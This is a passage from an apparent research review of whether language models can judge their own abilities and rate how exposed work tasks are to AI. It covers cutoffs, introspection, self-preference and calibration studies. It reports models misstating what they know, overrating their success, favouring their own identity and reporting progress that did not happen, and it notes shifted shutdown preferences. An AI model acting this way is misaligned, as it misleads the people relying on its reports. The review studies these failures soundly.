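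A developer's stated cutoff date can also mislead, because a model may know much less about the last year or two before it. On a benchmark about general news, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. It may also know less about recent AI, which would leave older systems overrepresented even within the period its training covers. But a model could have read more about AI than about other recent events.

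Another benchmark, FinDendro, gives even earlier dates for some models. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including share prices, inflation figures and interest-rate decisions. When asked for their cutoffs, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B all gave dates within a month of the developer's. The measured end of GPT-5's knowledge also matched. But Llama's accuracy fell towards chance after mid-2021, about two and a half years before its stated cutoff and more than two years before its last sharp drop on the news questions.

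The two benchmarks can disagree this much because they test different things. A major news event appears on thousands of pages, while the average exchange rate for one month appears on few, so a model may answer correctly about the event but not the rate. A single cutoff date therefore does not establish how much information a model has about any particular subject. Neither benchmark included questions about the abilities of AI systems, which an exposure rating depends on.

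Qian and colleagues also tested whether models can tell which facts they know. They offered each possible answer twice, once labeled as known and once as a guess. GPT-5 chose an answer labeled as known for 38% of the values. When it only had to pick a value, it was right 76% of the time, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. The 76% comes from a harder subset of the facts, so it is not strictly comparable with the 38%, but the gap also appears within that subset. For facts from before its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5 chose an answer labeled as a guess 46% of the time, yet it still picked the right value in three-quarters of those cases.

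For example, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the exact figure, $55.51, from four options. This shows recognition rather than unaided recall, but luck can't explain how often GPT-5 picked the right value after saying it didn't know it. Smaller models instead overstated what they knew. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen claimed to know about 70% of the values but picked the right one only 36% to 37% of the time.

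These results make it unwise to adjust a rater's scores based on its own account of how current its knowledge of AI is. Telling it to ignore what it has learned since a certain date may not work either. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, the share of answers that described the outcome as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The model still used the knowledge but mentioned it less. Similarly, if a researcher asks a 2026 model to rate tasks as if it were 2023, the ratings might look like a judgement from 2023 but still reflect later knowledge.

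Changing the date in the prompt can bring out knowledge that a model otherwise denies having. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o denied knowing about a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date, it gave the correct day in November. They caution that the model could have guessed, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. If the effect is real, the date given in a prompt could change which facts about AI a rater uses.

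Most prompts do not raise the question of dates. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as a limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. An exposure rubric can lead to the same kind of unflagged error, because it is about a task rather than recent events and has no label for "my information may be too old to judge".

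### Learning from reports of AI use

Models released since 2024 may have been trained on surveys of AI use at work, companies' accounts of what their customers do, and many posts by users. This makes their information more current, but it may also lead them to rate how often people use AI for a task instead of how much time AI could save. Yin, Vu and Persico suggested this might happen, and Henseke and colleagues tested for it in their British panel.

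Reports of use are reasonable evidence of ability, since people tend to keep using a tool that helps them, but they can mislead when something other than ability limits use. For example, a hospital may forbid its doctors to put patient notes into a chatbot that could summarise them well. There would then be few reports of doctors using chatbots this way, and a model that relied on such reports could underrate how well chatbots do the task.

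Henseke and colleagues found no general rise in exposure ratings from one model generation to the next. A rise would be expected if training on more text about AI simply led models to give higher ratings. As noted earlier, average exposure fell across Google's models and ended where it began across OpenAI's. Kauk likewise found that newer models did not give higher estimates of existential risk, although their answers were closer together.

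The exposure averages also count against the simplest prediction about cutoffs, that a model with more recent information about better AI will give higher ratings. Cutoffs could still have an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average of all nine raters, but its training text may describe better AI than its predecessors' text did, and it may also apply a stricter standard for counting a task as exposed.

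An unchanged average could also hide a shift towards the tasks that people use AI for, which Henseke and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models could detect. In simplified form, the test is

newer rating = a + b × older rating + d × use + error

where d is the drift: how much higher the newer model rates heavily used tasks than less used ones that the older model had rated the same. For use, they took each task's share of conversations with the assistant Claude and, in a separate version of the test, workers' own reports of using AI.

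d could be positive even if the newer model had not learned from reports of use. Suppose the older model rates two tasks at 0.5, but the correct ratings are 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. People will probably use AI more for the first. A newer model trained on no text about AI use, with errors independent of the older model's, will also tend to rate the first task higher. Use then helps predict the newer rating only because the older rating was inaccurate.

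Henseke and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison in reverse, predicting the older model's rating from AI use and the newer model's rating. The older model cannot have learned from reports published after its training, so any link between its ratings and use must have another source. If both models are equally accurate, errors in their ratings should produce about the same link in each direction. A stronger link in the forward direction suggests that something changed between the two models.

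The only significant drift was between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the test that measured use from Claude conversations. A task one interquartile range higher in use, about half the ranking, moved up by 0.17 of an interquartile range, or about 8 or 9 places in a ranking of 100. This was unlikely to be luck, even after correcting for the twelve comparisons. In the test that used workers' reports, the average drift was almost exactly zero and no pair of models showed a significant one. That test could easily have missed a small drift, because workers report their use imperfectly and successive models gave very similar ratings.

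The newer Gemini model may have learned from reports of how people use AI, or it may have become better at judging tasks. People tend to use AI where it saves time, so more accurate ratings would also match usage more closely.

Running the comparison in reverse does not settle this, because it only accounts for mistakes that are equally large in both models. If the newer model makes smaller mistakes, the forward link will be stronger even if that model learned nothing from reports of use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave lower ratings overall than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the drop was smaller for popular tasks. This could be because it had learned to discount tasks with no reported use, or because it had learned to recognise where a chatbot is no help.

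To tell the two apart, researchers would need tasks for which use and time savings differ, such as work that a chatbot speeds up in trials but for which employers forbid its use. A newer model should rate those tasks higher if its judgment has improved, but should still rate them low if it is repeating reports of use. Researchers could also train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the text about AI use. Kauk proposes a similar experiment for existential risk, in which developers would withhold the published estimates from training and see whether the models still answer 10%.

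## What models know about which model they are and how they behave

A model's training text contains little or nothing about how well the finished model performs, so a model rating its own abilities must rely on other sources: its developer's training on how to describe itself, information in the prompt, text about earlier models, or some access to its own workings. Such access would make the circularity an advantage, because GPT-4's ratings of itself would draw on information unavailable to an economist or another model.

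### Which model it is

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they were, and let them give several guesses with a probability for each. The study used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and included no system prompt (the instructions that a chat product places before the user's message). The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). In an ordinary chat product, the system prompt supplies these details. Economists who use models to rate thousands of tasks usually send the tasks through a programming interface, where a model may be unable to identify itself unless the prompt names it.

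The models also estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI compiles the index and set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier and Fable 5.2 is one of the top two models on the index.

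Some of this error may come from unfamiliarity with the index, because its numbers are arbitrary and a model that has seen few of them can only guess. A low estimate also doesn't necessarily lead to low exposure ratings, because the index measures performance on benchmarks, which may not match performance at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two top models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. Models can also overestimate themselves, and the 2025 post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* reports overconfidence about specific coding tasks.

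When Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own capabilities, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models that worked out their knowledge cutoff and assumed they were a model released after it. That inference is sensible, but anyone who knew the cutoff could make it. It also tends to point to a model that is too old, because models often place their cutoffs too early.

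Variengien suggests that models keep no memory of the very hard tasks they solved during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Their picture of themselves may come mainly from text about earlier models. If so, a late-2026 model rating itself might in effect be describing a 2025 model. The post is labelled "Quick experimental results", and its experiments did not directly test this hypothesis.

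Even when a model correctly says which model it is, the answer is weak evidence of self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) points out that when GPT-4o correctly says it is GPT-4o, it has probably learned this from fine-tuning data or the prompt. Misleading prompts can change the answer. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with prompts designed to confuse them about their identity, and those that named the wrong maker mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' chatbots are among the most discussed online, so the models may have been repeating familiar names.

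### Predicting their own behaviour

A model could know what it can do without knowing its own name. To test whether a model has private knowledge about itself, researchers check whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information does.

The comparison with an outsider matters because a model can describe itself correctly using clues that an outsider could also use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Other researchers gave the prompt and the sentence to a different model, which inferred the temperature just as well, so the first model's answer may not have required introspection. Binder and colleagues apply the same logic to ability. A model that correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication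 may have learned this from negative feedback in training, and another model shown that feedback could draw the same conclusion.

In their main experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. One type of question gave the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the model's response. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

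Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6% of the time. In a follow-up, GPT-4o was trained to behave more like a Claude model without being taught any new answers about itself. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

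Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its next word internally and then reports the requested property of it. This would explain why the method failed on long outputs, which a model cannot work out in one step. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer after a user questioned it. Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

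These limits matter for exposure ratings because most work tasks involve outputs much longer than a word. The raters also haven't been trained to predict their own behavior. Before that training, the tested models' self-predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models without special training. On each of three tests, guessing would score 50%:

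- **Word associations.** Models listed five words that they associated with a target word. In a separate session, they predicted which words they had listed. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 63%.
- **Refusals.** Models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them for dangerous information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%.
- **Difficulty.** Models sorted four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%.

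Across the three tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50%, less than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B at 58%. Some low scores may reflect formatting, because badly formatted answers counted as wrong. Larger models did better only at sorting questions by difficulty, which is also the test closest to judging ability. But the researchers did not check whether another model could have sorted the questions equally well, so the larger models' advantage may simply come from knowing more about which exam questions are hard.

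### Knowledge of AI models in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made that missing comparison. They tested models on nine evaluations, covering capability, bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour, and asked them to predict their own results. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured results, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. In the capability evaluation, the models predicted which exam subjects they would do well or badly in.

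| Basis for the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
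| Other models' measured results, with no question asked | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the exact test questions made predictions more accurate, but asking a model about itself did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's results better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. An exposure rater gets a line or two about a task and no example of the work, which is closer to seeing only a description of a test than to seeing its exact questions.

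The researchers also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between one model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the model-specific share is

1 − (r / c)²

For capability, this share was about 0.04, because the models mostly did worse on the same subjects. For some evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, it was about 0.97.

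If models are mostly good and bad at the same things, a rater with an accurate picture of AI in general could therefore rank tasks well by difficulty without private knowledge of itself. It may still misjudge its overall success rate, which a correlation doesn't measure. Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 could find the same subjects hard and still differ greatly in how many questions they get right. Exam subjects are also an imperfect stand-in for office work, where an agent's habits may affect the result more.

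More capable models showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and actual behavior was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models. The uncertainty ranges from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Where the larger models did predict their own behavior better, they also predicted other models' behavior better.

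When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model a record of its past results, the overall correlation rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records. Training models on their own records, as Binder and colleagues had done, improved some narrow predictions but also changed the models' behaviour, so the trained models partly described how they had behaved before training.

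### Signs of private knowledge

Some research has tested whether a model can predict its own success on a question better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to predict success from exam questions alone. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the two models also saw the answers they were judging, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

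Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that a model's internal activity can predict its success slightly better than another model's activity can. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activity as it read the question or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave no clear advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so one model's activity could also predict another's success. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

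The researchers think the advantage comes from memory, since each model retains different facts. A model might therefore have private information about whether it can recall a date, but this is a small part of judging whether a chatbot could halve the time an accountant spends on a tax return. The classifiers also read internal activity directly, so their success doesn't establish that a model would use the same information when asked for a rating.

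Other experiments test introspection more directly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a concept into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything. They could at least sometimes detect and describe the insertion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only have noticed that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed a model towards a concept without any change to its internal activity. Four open models often reported an inserted concept in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original experiment, so their results do not rule out a stronger ability in those models. In *LLM Introspection*,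 Shiller (2026) repeated such experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also interprets the Binder results cautiously. It accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do, but attributes this to the concepts each model has learned, not to awareness of its own processing. Even a firm finding that models can notice an inserted concept would not show that a model can rate its own usefulness, for example by estimating how much time it would save a paralegal.

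### What developers teach models to say about themselves

Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and rewarding preferred answers, can teach a model its name, its maker and how to describe its limits. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published documents describe the identity it trains Claude towards. Models can also learn stock disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI". A model trained to sound modest might underrate its ability on tasks it could do well.

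The evidence for such an effect on ability estimates is thin. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied disclaimers in eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Adding the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's, made disclaimers more common and statements such as "I feel" less common. In three of the models, removing a particular pattern of internal activity reduced the disclaimers and adding it increased them, while a random pattern of the same size had little effect.

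A model's description of itself can therefore change with the formatting while its abilities stay the same. But Maczan measured how models talked about themselves, and a model could add a disclaimer to an answer without lowering its rating of a task. Training can have wider effects on self-description. According to *The Role of Self-Concept*, when Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious, the models' stated preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring also changed. Training in modesty could similarly affect ability estimates, but Chua and colleagues did not examine those.

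In the closest evidence on ability, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted higher capability scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description. This suggests self-flattery more than modesty, but the researchers added the analysis after seeing the test results and treat it as descriptive.

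A model's self-estimate can count as flattering by this measure and still be too low, as with Variengien's models. Suppose a model's information is old, so it expects AI agents in general to succeed at 50% of a set of tasks. It predicts 60% for itself but would succeed at 80%. Its self-estimate is 10 points above its estimate for other agents and 20 points below its real success rate.

Researchers could test the effect on exposure ratings by giving the same rubric to a model before and after post-training. However, the ratings could also differ because post-training changes how well a model follows a rubric.

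### Favouring their own output

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade answers from other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models acting as graders recognise and favour their own text. Whether models can recognise their own text is disputed. Blandfort and Pawar recount that two studies found models could identify it more often than chance, while a later test of ten models found that they rarely could.

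A model that favours its own answers does not necessarily overrate its own abilities. If graders favour their own text because its style is familiar, that preference would not affect exposure ratings, because an exposure rater sees only a description of a task, such as "prepare quarterly tax returns", and not an answer whose phrasing it could recognise as its own.

A preference based on identity could still matter. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models either their true identity or that they were a rival model, then tested which names they associated with positive words. The models favored whichever identity they had been given. They didn't need to recognize any text to do this, so such a preference could affect a rating whenever the prompt names the target system and the rater identifies with it. GPT-4's original exposure prompt named OpenAI, which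 might have been enough to trigger the preference if GPT-4 took itself to be an OpenAI model.

A model that associates a name with positive words will not necessarily claim that the named product would halve the time a task takes. If the association does affect ratings, comparing raters from different companies could reveal a preference for a model's own maker, but not a preference for AI systems in general, which the raters would share. A researcher could also test whether a rater favors its own maker by giving it the same tasks twice and changing only the name of the target system.

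## How accurately models predict their own success on tasks

Variengien found that recent models underestimate their score on a general capability index. On particular tasks, however, models usually overestimate their chances of success. Researchers measure this by asking a model how likely it is to complete a task, letting it try, and comparing the forecast with the result. Exposure ratings can't be checked this way because there is no such result to compare them with.

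### Two measures and ten invented tasks

*In-advance confidence* is the probability of success that a model states before it tries a task. It is the self-estimate most similar to an exposure rating, because an exposure rater also sees only a description of the work. During or after the work, a model can also base its estimate on its attempt.

*Overconfidence* is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. If the result is negative, the model is underconfident.

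*Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. Researchers pair every task the model completed with every task it failed and calculate the share of pairs in which the completed task had the higher estimate. A tie counts as half. They call this share the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

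In the invented example below, a model estimates its chances on ten office tasks and then tries each one once.

| Task | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 0.98 | Success |
| Summarise a short report | 0.96 | Success |
| Draft a job advert | 0.94 | Success |
| Check an expense claim | 0.92 | Failure |
| Write a spreadsheet formula | 0.90 | Success |
| Reconcile a month of invoices | 0.88 | Failure |
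| Plan a delivery route | 0.85 | Failure |
| Prepare a tax return | 0.82 | Failure |
| Rebuild a company website | 0.80 | Failure |
| Audit a year of accounts | 0.75 | Failure |

The estimates average 0.88, but the model completes only four of the ten tasks, so it is overconfident by 48 percentage points. Pairing each of the four completed tasks with each of the six failed ones gives 24 pairs. The completed task has the higher estimate in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. In the remaining pair, the completed spreadsheet formula has a lower estimate than the failed expense claim.

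This model would be very good at choosing which of two tasks to attempt, but very bad at deciding whether to attempt either. Overconfidence is an error in the level of the estimates, while the AUROC depends only on their ranking, so subtracting 0.48 from every estimate would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC at 0.96. A model that estimated 0.40 for every task would have no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

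A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The model in the example sorts the tasks almost perfectly but scores 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

Luck also affects the results, since a model may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes confidence in a single answer from a model's expected accuracy on a question. If a model completes a task in six attempts out of ten, the right estimate is 0.6, although each attempt either succeeds or fails. Over many tasks, this luck mostly cancels out of the overconfidence figure, but it keeps the AUROC below 1 even when a model's estimates are exactly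 right.

### An early test with trained models

Some early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly before answering it. Estimates from models trained on trivia partly predicted which arithmetic, story-completion and coding questions the models would get right. But on these unfamiliar kinds of question, the estimates were often too high or too low overall.

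The researchers also compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. But the researchers acknowledged that a model trained to predict its own knowledge might mainly be learning how hard questions are in general, a problem Blandfort and Pawar later examined.

### Coding tasks, paid contracts and software repairs

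Exposure raters have had no such training. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ordinary models for a probability in words in three programming experiments.

In the first, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately attempted the same tasks. Some of the models can reason at length in hidden text before they reply, but the researchers switched this off because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

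Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and AUROC, which measures how well a model makes this distinction, appeared to rise. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. The Claude family had more room to improve, since most of its models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

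The rise in AUROC is better evidence than the fall in overconfidence that newer Claude models assessed their own abilities more accurately. Overconfidence can fall simply because a model succeeds more often. If a model always predicts an 85% chance of success and its success rate rises from 40% to 70%, its overconfidence shrinks from 45 percentage points to 15, even though its self-assessment hasn't changed.

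In the second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and cost it $1 if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers ran 512 of these nine-contract sequences.

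Some models became more cautious after failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal share, and its profits rose. Profits also rose considerably for the other Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about nothing. Larger models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Even a weak ability to tell them apart can raise a model's earnings if it declines the tasks it rates least likely to succeed. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts, can fulfil 50 of them, and gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it declines the 50 with the lowest estimates and fulfils 30 of the rest, it earns $10.

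The estimates stayed too high, and every model's average predicted success rate was still above 50% at the ninth contract. The models' choices were roughly rational given those estimates, with some risk aversion, so a small drop in confidence could lead them to accept far fewer contracts. The stated probabilities strongly predicted the models' choices, which answers the objection that such probabilities might be meaningless.

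In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also uses eventual success as its prediction target, because many different routes can lead to a solution and so it is often unclear whether any single step is correct.

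All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which helped at first. But it also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. Most OpenAI models' discrimination improved as they worked. However, only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing than at the first step.

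The four reasoning models tested did no better than the other models on either measure, and sometimes did worse. The researchers had also expected reasoning models to do better, because their training might encourage them to notice mistakes and change course.

### Newer agents

The models in those experiments are now old, but overconfidence persists in newer ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Before any work began, a copy of each model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success. It could not run anything.

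In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models even less information. The models saw only the description of a task that an agent would carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal, such as configuring a server or processing data. The study compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its chance of success than a single attempt. The table includes the easier of the study's two benchmarks.

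| Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software problems | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software problems | 99% | 22% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software problems | 64% | 27% | 37 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | 80% | 42% | 38 points |

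On the software problems, the models' predictions barely separated the tasks they solved from the tasks they failed. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is chance. With only 100 tasks, even the two higher figures are hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-5.2-Codex had a Brier score of 0.33 (lower is better). Predicting its overall success rate of 35% for every task would have scored 0.23.

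The three models, each from a different company, also made the same mistakes. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, they all made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. These forecasts were about what AI could do, while the earlier examples of shared error came from quizzes and world events.

The terminal results suggest that a model's forecasts can depend little on how good it is. The three models' predicted success rates were within 9 points of each other, while their actual success rates differed by 31 points. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident mainly because it solved more tasks. On a task that involved logging in to a server, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chances at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

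All three models gave lower estimates on the harder of the two terminal benchmarks, but their estimates fell by less than their success rates, so their overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. Some forecasts for individual tasks were very good. On a task that involved registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

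Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the work, and the results differ from those for the older Sonnet models. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell about as much on tasks it would complete as on tasks it would fail, so it became underconfident without getting better at telling them apart. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model review the work so far, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work.

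Models might be overconfident partly because they favour their own work, so Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini models judge finished code from both. The GPT model rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, but the Gemini model rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of code, and self-preference cannot explain overconfidence about a competitor's work.

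### The latest models and work outside coding

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of engineering work, includes the most recent models. It gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, 26 long tasks. Besides software, the tasks included designing an electric aircraft, sizing the frames of concrete buildings and working out where a series of earthquakes had occurred. Models could test their work on example cases, but the final score depended on hidden ones.

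After each run, the model read the log of what it had done and forecast its score on the hidden cases. All fourteen models forecast too high, by 21 points out of 100 on average. The smallest average error was 13 points and the largest, for Gemini 4 Argon, was 40. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time but did so 55% of the time, and in nearly all the misses the true score was below the range.

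The forecasts were more useful for ranking attempts. Each model attempted each task eight times, and choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have. As with the ten invented tasks, the estimates were far too high overall but partly in the correct order, though the pattern was milder here.

Much of the error came from expecting the hidden cases to resemble the examples. Models predicted that they would score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but they scored about 18 points lower. In about half of the runs, the model mentioned a risk that its work would not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were too high by just as much as the rest.

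The models made these forecasts after the work, so they are only indirect evidence of how confident the newest models are beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between confidence before and after may be modest for some models. GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by 35 points before the work and 39 after it, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 37 before and 34 after. But Gemini 3 Pro's overconfidence fell from 77 points to 55.

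The choice of tasks matters more. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, and the SWE-bench Pro tasks are difficult too. A model that forecasts sensibly on ordinary jobs may still look overconfident on tasks that researchers picked because models struggle with them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of a range of tasks, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A figure such as 21 points therefore describes the tasks it was measured on and would be a poor correction for forecasts about everyday office work.

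*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for household tasks. Eight models that handle both images and text controlled a simulated person in 39 indoor scenes, with tasks such as putting a key on a table. The simulation sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by moving an object. As the models worked, their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate, but the models increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed setbacks.

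*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 12 models and 38 kinds of task, including translating proverbs, recognising emotions and simplifying text. The models gave most of their ratings after answering. Their confidence was again too high, and ratings of how much effort a task took, or of the model's ability to do it, usually separated successes from failures better. On the standard tasks, the best single rating had an AUROC about 8 to 10 points higher than confidence did, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A model may therefore have more information about its chances of success than its confidence ratings show.

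### Comparisons with people

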